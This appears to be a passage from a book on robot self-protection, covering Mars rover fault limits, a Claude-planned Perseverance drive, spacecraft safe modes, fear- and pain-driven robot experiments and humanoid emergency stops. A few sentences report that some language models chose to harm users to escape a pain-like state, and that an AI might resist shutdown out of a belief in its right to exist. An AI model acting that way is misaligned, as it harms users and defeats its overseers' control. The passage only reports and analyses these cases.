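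A rover that keeps spinning its wheels in sand digs itself in, so planners set two slip limits for each day's drive. Exceeding the "fast" limit stops the rover immediately, while the "slow" limit stops it only after several consecutive measurements above a threshold. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Curiosity became partly embedded in 2014, but its slip protection ended the drive early.

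Limits on motor current help detect a wheel straining against a rock. On Perseverance, which landed in 2021, one such limit tripped when a motor drew more than 2.5 amperes for over two seconds (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*). Other limits protect the arm, which stops if the force on it gets too high or if the rover's tilt changes during drilling.

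In Curiosity's first seven years, fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of 738 drives, 63 of them because of limits on mobility. Rankin and colleagues calculate that the rover still covered 91.7 per cent of the distance its planners had asked for. A stopped rover can usually continue once the team has looked at the data, so a false alarm tends to delay it by days and seldom ends the mission.

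A protective response can also do damage. When one of Perseverance's steering motors stalled against a rock, its brake sometimes closed while the motor was still turning, which can wear down both. Engineers allow each mobility motor five of these "hard-brakes" over the whole mission, and one motor had three in 156 sols (Martian days). The team stopped driving until they found the cause. Perseverance controls its brakes in pairs, so the stalled motor's brake could not close until the other motor in the pair had stopped, and in the meantime the stalled motor sprang backwards. The engineers changed the settings so that the current limit would trip before the stall response and bring the motor to rest under control. This prevented hard-brakes, but *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of new current faults on easy ground, which the team traced to the altered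 settings.

Planners can also turn a protection off. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and the resulting faults ended two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the fault and required one successful slip measurement every 20 m. They chose 20 m because the ground had proved firm and, according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without advancing. The rover failed to get a measurement for the first 26 m, then reached terrain with more visible features and continued normally. The planners had to set this override before the drive and decide then how far they could trust the rover without its usual check.

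### How much Perseverance drives itself

In October 2026 Perseverance set the record for distance driven on another world. It had covered 45.22 km, just more than the 45.16 km Opportunity drove over a much longer mission. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) reports that Perseverance relied on its navigation system, AutoNav, for about 90 per cent of its distance, compared with about 5 per cent for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

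The 90 per cent figure needs some care. Maimone and colleagues break down the distance up to December 2025 by driving mode:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the terrain and steers around hazards | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the terrain and stops before a hazard | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the route from Earth and ignores any map it makes | 23.4% |

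Verma and colleagues explain that the "over 90 per cent" also includes unguarded driving during which the rover mapped and analysed the terrain but did not use the results to protect itself. This made up 15.3 per cent of the total in their figures up to September 2024. A better figure for driving in which Perseverance could choose its own way around hazards is therefore about 75 per cent, still far more than any earlier rover. In *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) give the previous record as Opportunity's 2.4 km.

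The rover searches over possible paths. *MLNav* (2022) describes a typical setting in which it considers 14 turns on the spot, then 11 arcs of 3 m with different curvatures, then another 11 arcs, for a total of 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths reaching about 6 m ahead. The software checks paths for collisions and judges the terrain under each wheel separately. It must also avoid "keep-out" areas that humans have drawn on the map, so the rover chooses its path within limits its supervisors set in advance.

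Earlier rovers could do some of this, but slowly. Curiosity takes an average of 47 seconds to process one visual odometry measurement. Perseverance has a second computer for images that does this in milliseconds and lets the rover plan while it moves. Perseverance averaged about 93 m an hour when it avoided hazards by itself and 82 m an hour in unguarded driving, so planners no longer have to give up speed for protection.

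Engineers had limited AutoNav to tilts of 16 degrees or less, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. This limit hardly mattered for three years. In March 2024, Perseverance entered steeper, rockier ground, and its drives kept ending with a "no path" fault, meaning that the software had found no route within its safety limits. For two months, human planners sent the rover only as far as they could see. It averaged 43 m per drive, compared with 130 m for drives with AutoNav.

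The rover did not damage itself in those two months, but the cautious setting greatly restricted its driving. Engineers then used simulations to find which limits they could relax, and the rover went on to climb slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously. They could raise the slope limit because they had learned more about the rover and the ground.

### A route from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. JPL's engineers used Claude for work that human planners normally do. It examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

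Before sending the plan, the engineers ran its commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL's announcement, the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic says the engineers made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images Claude used, so the drivers divided the route more finely.

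Claude planned the route on Earth, where people had time to inspect and correct the plan. On Mars, the rover still evaluated paths between waypoints without Claude, as an animation of the second drive shows. If Claude had sent it towards a boulder that was invisible from orbit, AutoNav would have been available to steer around it. The engineers estimate that this approach could halve the time needed to plan a route, though two drives with human review provide little evidence of how often the plans would contain a serious mistake.

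### When stopping would lose the mission

Safe mode is useful only if the mission can wait. In November 2010 Cassini, which was orbiting Saturn, entered safe mode nine days before a planned flyby of the moon Titan. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reported that engineers thought the craft was unlikely to resume full operations in time. But 53 more Titan flybys were planned, so losing some of the science from one was acceptable.

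When Cassini reached Saturn on 1 July 2004, it had to fire its engine for 96.4 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it had stopped and waited for instructions, it might have missed the orbit it had travelled almost seven years to reach. The *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* (2004) shows that signals took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have helped in time. Had the engine failed as soon as it started, they would have found out about 12 minutes before the burn was due to end, and their reply would have reached Cassini about 72 minutes after the scheduled end.

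The engineers therefore put everything Cassini needed on board. They activated the critical sequence of commands eight days ahead and then limited other activity so that less could go wrong. According to Spaceflight Now, they sent the last command the weekend before. If the main engine shut down early, which would normally be a reason to drop the task, the computer was to switch to the spare and carry on braking.

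A simple calculation shows why the same craft needs different rules at different times. Let $p$ be the chance that carrying on after a fault destroys the craft, and $f$ the share of the mission's remaining value that it would lose by stopping. If stopping is otherwise safe, the craft should stop when

$$p > f$$

For the 2010 Titan flyby, $f$ was at most about 1 in 54, or 2 per cent, if we count only the flybys and treat them as equally valuable. A fault with a 5 per cent chance of destroying Cassini was therefore a good reason to stop. At orbit insertion, $f$ was close to 1, so it was worth continuing even with a fault that had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the spacecraft. The same applies to a landing, because a craft that is already falling cannot safely pause.

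A spacecraft's engineers make this comparison for it. They estimate what the mission would lose if the spacecraft stopped in each phase, decide how self-protection ranks against the task, and load the corresponding rules. The makers of Asimov's Speedy fixed one strength of self-protection for every errand, but people could change Cassini's self-protection setting before the phase in which it mattered.

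NASA's New Horizons probe was due to make its only pass of Pluto on 14 July 2015. On 4 July, its main computer was loading the commands for the flyby while compressing earlier observations for storage, and together the two jobs overloaded the processor. The craft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode, stopped its observations and signalled to Earth (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*).

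This was the right response for that date. Controllers lost contact for less than 90 minutes, then used data from the backup computer to diagnose the problem. Each exchange with the craft took nine hours, but they had ten days available. They found a timing flaw in the commands and no fault in the hardware or software, and scheduled the return to normal science for 7 July.

The same response on 14 July would have ruined the flyby, because the craft would have travelled far past Pluto during the three days it waited for people to fix the problem. Engineers had therefore prepared a different set of rules for the flyby, known as encounter mode. The craft would still detect and contain a fault, for example by switching computers, but would then return to its planned observations without waiting for permission from Earth.

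The July fault shows a weakness in encounter mode. Restarting the plan works well if a part has failed and a spare can replace it. But if the plan itself is at fault, as it was on 4 July, a craft that resumes it may hit the same overload again, this time with nobody able to step in. The engineers had to remove that risk beforehand, and NASA said that no similar operation was planned for the rest of the encounter.

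## Experimental robots given fear, pain or needs

Some researchers have given robots something like an animal's needs, fears or pain, partly because they hoped a general motive to avoid harm would protect the robots from dangers that stair sensors and fault protection miss.

### Keeping a body within limits

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, make the most ambitious case for giving robots a motive to protect themselves. The two neuroscientists start from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, chemical balance and other conditions within the limits it needs to survive. An animal that gets cold feels bad and looks for warmth. In their view, feelings reflect the state of the body and steer behaviour towards what it needs. Ordinary robots have no use for feelings, because people keep them charged, connected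 and at a comfortable temperature.

Man and Damasio propose making robots vulnerable, though they do not report having built one. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggest soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut that threatened its insides. Deep learning, which uses layered artificial neural networks, would connect events outside the robot with changes inside it. They argue that a robot that had to maintain its own body would have a reason to care about outcomes, and that instead of relying on programmed responses it "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters". They support this mainly by analogy with evolution, because they think advanced human thought grew out of the problem of keeping the body alive.

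Homeostasis is easy to turn into a formula for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If $x$ is something the robot can measure about itself and $x^*$ is its set point, the reward is the reduction in the distance between them:

$$r = |x^* - x_{\text{before}}| - |x^* - x_{\text{after}}|$$

If the battery's set point is 80 per cent, charging from 50 to 70 per cent gives a reward of 30 − 10 = 20, and a trip that drains it from 50 to 40 per cent gives a reward of 30 − 40 = −10.

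Because the formula doesn't name specific hazards such as hot pipes or steep slopes, a robot with a set point for motor temperature could learn to avoid anything that overheats the motor, including things its designers never imagined. But someone still has to choose what the robot measures. Quince's snagged cable at Fukushima, for example, would not have shown up in its battery level or temperature until it was too late. The robot also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, and it can't learn from a fall down a stairwell that destroys it.

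### Learning what to fear

Sanchez, Sahin and Ororbia (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tested a software agent in environments where some states end the attempt and give the agent no useful feedback. They added an internal reward modelled on the early development of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. The agent learned to avoid the fatal states and could still solve the environments. When they changed the threshold for the fear response, it showed a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. The Perseverance rover, which has no fear response, had a similar problem when a cautious tilt limit kept ending its drives.

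Fear can also compete with a need. *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model* describes a simulated animal in a space of 10 by 6 metres with two energy sources, the nearer one behind a dangerous area. Without the dangerous area, the animal always goes to the nearer source. When the researchers include it, the software multiplies the path towards danger by the level of fear and subtracts the result from the animal's plan. The choice should then depend on how badly the animal needs energy. No rule forbids it to enter the dangerous area, and a hungry enough animal would go in without being ordered to.

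Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2014), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, gave a real robot fear as a motivation that guides its behaviour in dangerous situations. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (2025) combines fear with curiosity and reports higher success rates and more efficient driving, both in simulation and in the real world. *Brain-SAD* (2026) builds a fear-based constraint into a controller for self-driving cars.

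*A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025) draws on a theory that the brain handles danger by two routes. A slow "high road" uses reasoning and experience, while a fast "low road" through the amygdala uses raw sensory data. The paper's controller imitates the low road. A filter processes the incoming data, a learning program in the role of the amygdala adjusts the robot's priorities, and a predictive controller plans movements a short way ahead within the limits of the task.

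Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025) reports that in one simulated scenario with several kinds of moving hazard, the fearful robot stayed about 3.1 m from the dangerous objects, while two conventional robots came within 30 and 80 cm. One conventional robot used a standard predictive controller. The other used artificial potential fields, in which obstacles push the robot away and the goal pulls it in, much as Asimov's laws pushed and pulled his robot Speedy. The fearful robot also took a smoother path to its target, so it seems to have gained safety without doing its task worse.

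The distance alone proves little, because a designer could program a conventional controller to stay 3.1 m away. A robot that always kept that distance would also be useless in most corridors. The more interesting claim is that the controller adapts better to obstacles of different risk levels. Usai describes the approach as very reactive and best suited to quick, short-term decisions. The simulated task was to get past hazards to a target, not to approach a hazard because a person needs the robot there.

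### A rover that runs away

Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, simulated a delivery rover with a drone in pursuit. The rover calculates its risk from changes in the drone's distance, sound and speed, and from its own battery level:

$$r_{\text{total}} = 0.25\,r_{\text{distance}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{sound}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{speed}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{battery}}$$

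At low risk, the rover continues its delivery. Above one threshold, it flees by doubling its speed towards its destination. Above a higher threshold, it zigzags unpredictably, and above the highest, it heads for a hiding place.

Chiu and colleagues generated 150 random starting layouts and ran each with all three responses, with only fleeing, and with no protection. They did this for both a persistent drone and a cautious one that gives up while it still has enough battery to get home.

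| Rover's protection | Persistent drone: delivered | Persistent drone: captured | Cautious drone: delivered | Cautious drone: captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 116 | 32 | 143 | 6 |
| Fleeing only | 138 | 12 | 145 | 2 |
| None | 138 | 11 | 145 | 5 |

The full set of responses made the rover less safe and worse at its job against the persistent drone. The responses saved 8 of the 11 rovers that the drone had caught without them, but lost 29 of the 138 that had arrived safely without them. The rover sometimes moved closer to the drone on its way to the hiding place. At other times its risk score rose and fell, so it went back and forth between the hiding place and its destination, much like Speedy on Mercury, while the drone closed in.

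Fleeing alone made almost no difference against the persistent drone. Against the cautious one, it cut captures from 5 to 2, which is too small a change to mean much. Chiu and colleagues emphasise the distance between rover and drone, which fleeing increased in 114 of the 138 persistent-drone runs without a capture. Distance seems a weak measure of success for a delivery robot, though they say such behaviours should be designed to beat "doing nothing".

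The risk score may be part of the cause. Its formulas measure how fast the danger is growing by dividing by the variation in the readings, whereas an ordinary slope divides by the variation in time. As printed, they therefore score a slow approach as more dangerous than a fast one. This could be a misprint, but it would explain how a weighted average of numbers that should lie between 0 and 1 could exceed the two higher thresholds, 30 and 40. Chiu and colleagues did not test the mechanism on a physical rover or with a person ordering the rover towards the drone.

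### Artificial pain

In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) wanted to give robots pain because engineers had done a lot to protect people from robots but much less to protect robots from damage. The idea looks perverse, since, as the technology site Refractor points out, insensitivity to pain makes robots useful in places like Fukushima.

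Their software models a skin 2 cm thick, with artificial neurons that respond to how deep, how fast and how hard an object presses. It sorts each contact into one of four classes:

- **No pain:** the robot compensates for the push and carries on with its task.
- **Light pain:** it retreats smoothly and returns when the contact ends.
- **Moderate pain:** it retreats faster and farther, and takes longer to recover.
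- **Severe pain:** it abandons the task. The motors only hold up the arm's weight and damp its movement, so that it gives way when pushed, and it can't resume until a person steps in.

Kuehn and Haddadin tested pain reactions on a real robot arm with a sensitive fingertip. The arm had to hold its position while a person pressed the fingertip with a finger, and its reaction depended on the class of pain. When they touched it with a cup of boiling water, it moved each joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds before starting to return. This reaction protected the arm but interrupted its task. The test did not include an order to keep touching the cup.

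The pain reflex is a self-protection function despite its name, because fixed thresholds determine the robot's response. When the pain is severe, the robot also leaves the problem to a person, as the WPI-CMU robot did when it froze at the DARPA finals.

Newer designs put the reflex in the skin. Agenda Digitale's *Il robot che “prova dolore”* describes an electronic skin that Xinge Yu's group at City University of Hong Kong published in December 2025. When someone presses too hard on the robot's arm, the skin sends a signal straight to the motors, and the arm jerks back before the central processor has processed the contact. The skin also sends a pulse about every 90 seconds when nothing is touching it. If a cut stops the pulse, the robot can tell where the damage is. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* adds that moderate pressure also triggers the reflex if it lasts long enough, and that the skin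 uses 5.6 milliwatts under heavy contact, compared with about 118 for existing electronic skins.

The Hong Kong group can adjust the pain threshold. A low threshold makes the robot pull away from a firm handshake, while a high one lets it tolerate forces that do permanent damage. Sensitive skin can also help a robot do its task. Łysoń (2026), in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć*, describes a Chinese robot hand that pulled back from a needle and used the same skin to pick up a pencil lead half a millimetre thick.

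### When a need competes with an order

The experiments mostly measured how well robots avoid danger. The owner of a bomb-disposal robot must also know how it behaves when a person orders it into danger, a situation in which having needs of its own is a disadvantage.

If designers square the distances in the homeostatic formula, a need becomes more urgent the farther the robot is from its set point. With the set point again at 80 per cent, adding 10 points of charge earns a reward of 100 when the battery is at 70 per cent and 1,100 when it is at 20. If obeying an order earns 500 and the robot can't obey and recharge at the same time, it will obey when its charge is above 50 per cent and go off to recharge when it is below. The robot may therefore obey an order one day and not the next, and the operator may not know why.

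The designers could make the robot always put the order ahead of its need for charge by raising the reward for obedience above 1,500, the most that 10 points of charge can earn. But they would have to do the same for every other need that might conflict with an order, and drives were meant to spare them from having to foresee everything. Needs could also bring a robot into conflict with people. Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reports a study in which some language models chose to harm users to escape a pain-like state.

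Man and Damasio respond by proposing two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. They argue that a robot whose feelings depended on those of others would behave ethically. Science News finds this a bit optimistic. Even if empathy worked, it would do more to stop the robot from hurting people than to make it obey them. An operator who sends a robot to take a radiation reading is usually calm and at a safe distance, so empathy gives the robot little reason to go.

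In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, agrees that a robot needs some self-preservation, or it will ruin itself in avoidable collisions and never go for repairs. But he sees no need for it to fear death. He argues that people evolved that fear because they had to live long enough to raise children, whereas an AI can back up its mind and move to a new body. It should therefore value its mind highly and its body only modestly.

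Fisher turns this into a weighted sum:

$$\kappa_1\phi_1 + \kappa_2\phi_2 + \kappa_3\phi_3$$

Here $\phi_1$ covers changes in the health of the people an action affects, $\phi_2$ changes in their well-being, including their property, and $\phi_3$ changes in the state of the AI's own mind. The weights $\kappa$ set how much each matters. In effect, the AI may do anything that doesn't make the total worse. The robot's body has no term of its own, so it counts at most as somebody's property. A robot with a recent backup would lose very little by this measure if a rescuer sent it into a burning house. One that had been out of radio contact for hours would have more to lose, just when its operator couldn't override it.

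If engineers get the weights right and the AI can't change them, self-preservation of this kind need not threaten people. But Fisher expects any limits to be "soft", as human rules against killing are, and he thinks that even an AI without fear might resist being switched off because it believed it had a right to exist. He considers the early period, when AIs are few and vulnerable, the most dangerous, and would limit their capabilities until they are widespread and accepted.

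### Whether fixed limits would do

A sceptic can accept all the safety gains in these experiments and still see no use for a drive. Kuehn and Haddadin achieved their gains with thresholds. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) argue that safe learning methods for robots often neglect quick, low-level reflexes, and they propose adding some. Such reflexes can protect a robot while it learns an unrelated task, and commercial robot arms already stop when they detect a collision.

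Prediction is another alternative. Robohub's *simulation based internal models for safer robots* describes a robot that moved down a corridor among other moving robots, using an internal simulation to compare 34 possible next actions. Sometimes the best action was to stand still. The researchers compared it with simple collision avoidance in 88 simulations and 54 runs with real robots. Such a robot can respond to situations nobody programmed it for, as long as its simulation covers the relevant physics, and it doesn't need a general wish to survive.

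Defenders of a drive can answer that fixed limits don't learn. In *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*, Navarro-Guerrero used pain-like signals to teach a system to anticipate harm from sounds that came before it, which a fixed threshold cannot do. This shows that a damage signal is useful for learning, but it doesn't establish Man and Damasio's stronger claim that a robot with needs would cope better with dangers its designers had not considered. Testing that claim would require exposing a robot with needs and a robot with good fixed limits to a hazard that neither design team knew about. The delivery rover and the pain reflex faced only dangers that their designers had chosen.

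### Sending a robot that can suffer

People send robots into reactors so that nobody gets hurt. If a robot really suffered, this reason would be weaker, because its owners would have to count its suffering too.

Haddadin rejects the comparison with human pain. In an interview with his university, TUM (2021), he said that robots are tools and that artificial pain is "nothing more than a technical signal". That seems right for his own reflex, which compares sensor readings with thresholds. Agenda Digitale doesn't claim that the Hong Kong robot suffers either, but objects that we have no instrument for detecting whether it does. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that even a complete account of the brain processes involved in pain would not explain why they feel like anything. A more sophisticated robot could therefore begin to suffer without anyone noticing.

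Man and Damasio can't easily use Haddadin's answer, because they want machines with an equivalent of feeling. An owner could perhaps switch off the robot's pain before a dangerous job, much as the Hong Kong group can raise its threshold, but the robot would then lose its protection when it most needed it. Designers who only want to protect the hardware have good reason to use a signal that the robot doesn't feel. If Man and Damasio are right that a machine needs feeling to care about outcomes, such a signal would not be enough. The robots best able to cope with unforeseen dangers would then be those with feelings, which would also make them the hardest to justify sending into danger.

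## Factory robots and humanoids when stopping is itself a danger

A factory arm that works beside people reacts to touch much like a robot with Kuehn and Haddadin's pain reflex, but mainly to protect the person. It usually makes a protective stop, halting and staying still until it is safe to move again.

### Detecting a contact

The arm can detect a touch without any skin. Its software knows the weight of each link and of the load, so it can calculate the torque, or turning force, that each motor should need for the current movement. It then compares this with the torque it measures:

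$$\tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{expected}}$$

If a joint is expected to need 20 newton-metres (N·m) of torque but its motor is producing 26, something is pushing back with 6 N·m. If the contact is half a metre from the joint, the force is 12 newtons, roughly the weight of a bag of flour. The arm stops when the difference between expected and actual torque passes a threshold. An unexpectedly heavy part in the gripper produces the same signal as contact with a person, so a very low threshold causes false stops, while a high one lets the arm press harder before it reacts.

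The software repeats this check on every pass of its control loop. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives about 1,000 passes a second for the motor control of one new humanoid, and good industrial arms run at similar rates. A bystander needs perhaps a second to reach a stop button.

To see why the difference matters, suppose an arm with an effective moving mass $m$ of 4 kg traps a hand against a table, and the hand gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$ = 75,000 N/m. (These numbers are illustrative.) Even if the motors add nothing after contact, the force rises to

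$$F = v\sqrt{km}$$

which is 137 newtons at 0.25 m/s and 548 at 1 m/s. In both cases it peaks after about 11 milliseconds. The loop has time for 11 passes, and the bystander is about a hundred times too late. But even the software can't take much speed out of an arm in 11 milliseconds, so an arm that may touch people has to be moving slowly before it does.

### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

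ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main safety standard for industrial arms. In February 2025, ISO published a second edition of Part 2, which covers applications and the cells robots work in (ISO, 2025). According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new edition absorbed an earlier specification for robots working with people, including the two standard protections, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting.

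With separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops so that it is always at rest before the two can meet. In outline, the distance it must keep is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $d_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. $C$ is a margin for sensor error and for a hand that reaches out ahead of the body.

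For example, a person might walk briskly towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm stops in another 0.3 s, the person covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. With a margin of 0.20 m, the required separation is 1.09 m. More than half of that is due to the person's own walking, which the robot can't control. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s with the same brakes, the required separation falls to 0.51 m.

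Mantis Robotics (2026) claims the first safety certification to ISO 10218 for a fast industrial arm without a fence. The arm reaches 900 mm and moves at up to 10 m/s. If it took 0.1 s to react at that speed, it would travel a metre, more than its own reach, before it began to brake. It can therefore use its top speed only when nobody is near, and the company says the arm adjusts its speed automatically to what it detects.

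Force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. The designer can solve the force equation for speed to get a speed limit. In the trapped-hand example, a limit of 100 newtons would restrict the arm to 0.18 m/s. A lighter arm could move faster, as could a padded one, because padding lowers the stiffness.

The danger also depends on what the arm is holding. An arm that is harmless with a foam pad may be dangerous with a blade at the same force. The 2025 edition reflects this. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead, as the automation supplier IDEC points out.

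### Why a walking robot breaks the scheme

Separation and force limits both rely on a stopped robot being harmless. This is nearly always true for an arm bolted to the floor, and the surest way to stop one is to cut the power to its motors. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stand. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes the standard power cut, Safe Torque Off, as a new hazard for humanoids, because 70 kg or more of metal then falls to the floor. Synapticon offers its own safety architecture as the solution, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the hazard follows from basic physics.

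techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives the weight of Digit 5, the 2026 humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, as 129 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m in a fall, gravity releases

$$129 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ joules}$$

The arm that trapped the hand at 0.25 m/s had about an eighth of a joule of kinetic energy. Limiting motor force does not protect against a humanoid's fall, because gravity supplies the force after the motors lose power. If the legs give way completely, the drop takes about 0.4 s.

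A separation distance still helps, but it has to grow. A walking robot cannot brake like an arm, since it may have a foot in the air and need another step to come to rest. Suppose it takes 0.8 s to stop from 1 m/s:

| Robot | Person's walking | Robot's movement | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |
| Arm at 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
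| Walking robot at 1 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 2.14 m |

If the robot might also topple towards the person at the end of its stop, the designer has to add its height to the separation distance. Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall, which brings the total to almost 4 m, and few warehouse aisles would have that much free space.

For a humanoid, then, keeping its balance protects both the robot and the people around it. Owners of bomb-disposal robots had to choose between the machine and the mission, but a humanoid's owner usually wants it upright for both reasons. Falls are also expensive. Digit 5 costs about $200,000, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree's new H2-X, a humanoid meant for security and rescue work, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Japanese researchers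 have tried airbags, and Ackerman, a robotics journalist, reports that one humanoid came through a test fall without severe damage. An airbag might also soften the blow to a bystander, though the test was about the robot.

### A stop that comes down first

A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power immediately, while a category 1 stop uses that power to bring the machine to rest before cutting it. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a category 1 stop on an earlier Digit. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

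*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility arrived at this in stages. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication failed. Next, the company put a separate safety computer on board, which could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision, and added the category 1 stop, which also works when the robot loses contact. Agility still kept every Digit in the field behind barriers.

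A command to stop can come from anywhere, but the robot's onboard computer has to determine how the robot comes down, which makes this a clear case of local autonomy.

China's standard for humanoids requires a robot that loses contact with its control system to freeze or slowly lower its arms, and not thrash about, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). A few months later, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid seems to have done what the standard forbids. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that it fell onto its back during a demonstration and flung its arms and legs about while engineers struggled to restrain it. A columnist for Mint writes that they had to pin it down to switch it off.

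Videos show the thrashing, but its cause is much less certain. NDTV says only that the remote connection "reportedly" failed, and neither outlet names the maker or gives its explanation. A balance controller that did not detect the fall might keep moving the legs to regain balance, which would produce similar thrashing, but several other faults would too.

Whatever the cause, the robot was already on the floor, so an immediate power cut would have been the right way to stop it, though not a few seconds earlier, when it could still fall. A humanoid's safety controller therefore has to detect the robot's posture before selecting how to stop. The Mint columnist wants every household robot to have a hardware switch that cuts power to movement and doesn't rely on Wi-Fi or on the robot's compliance. Such a switch would have stopped the robot in Beijing, but pressing it while a robot is standing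 over a child would make the robot fall on the child.

### The robot that kneels

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and intends it to work without barriers. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer gives a commercial reason, saying that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

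Agility Robotics' Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and its response depends on how close they are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or stands still for someone at a distance, and may fold its legs and sit if they come very close. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts this with robots that switch off and then need a restart. A separate safety controller triggers the response, and lights or sounds signal what the robot is about to do.

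*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Digit is following a programmed rule for the person's benefit, although the movement looks like fear. Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass in a controlled way, which leaves little energy for a fall to release, and the motors can then switch off. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* lists switching off the motors among the robot's responses.

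So far the evidence comes from Agility itself. Its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, but those models needed barriers, so the hours aren't evidence of how well a Digit behaves around people when there are no barriers. Early customers will get the new robot in the first half of 2027.

### Kneeling too soon or too late

Kneeling too often and kneeling too rarely both have drawbacks. Suppose that 30 people an hour pass within 5 m of the robot, and that kneeling and getting up again takes 40 s. A robot that kneels for all of them loses 20 minutes of every hour. If it instead pauses for 10 s for each of the 27 who stay more than 2 m away, and kneels only for the three who come closer, it loses six and a half minutes. This graded response makes the robot worth using, but it depends on the robot judging distance correctly every time.

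That is a demanding requirement. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. At 30 encounters with people an hour over a 20-hour working day, the same rate would mean six mishandled encounters a day. Agility acknowledges the problem, saying in its own account that developers must measure how often AI models fail in safety functions and keep checking them after deployment.

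Kneeling also takes time. If the robot needs 0.1 s to detect a person and 1.2 s to kneel, someone who walks round a corner 2.5 m away at 1.6 m/s reaches it after 1.6 s, when it has finished kneeling. Someone who appears 1.5 m away reaches it after 0.9 s, while it is still moving. A cautious designer would slow the robot before blind corners or install sensors in the building to detect people beyond them.

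The opposite danger is that a robot does too much to stay on its feet. If someone bumps into a robot whose centre of mass is 1 m high, hard enough to set that centre of mass moving at 0.9 m/s, the robot must put a foot about 29 cm away, at the capture point, to come to rest. It has a fraction of a second to step there, and the person who bumped into it may be standing on that spot.

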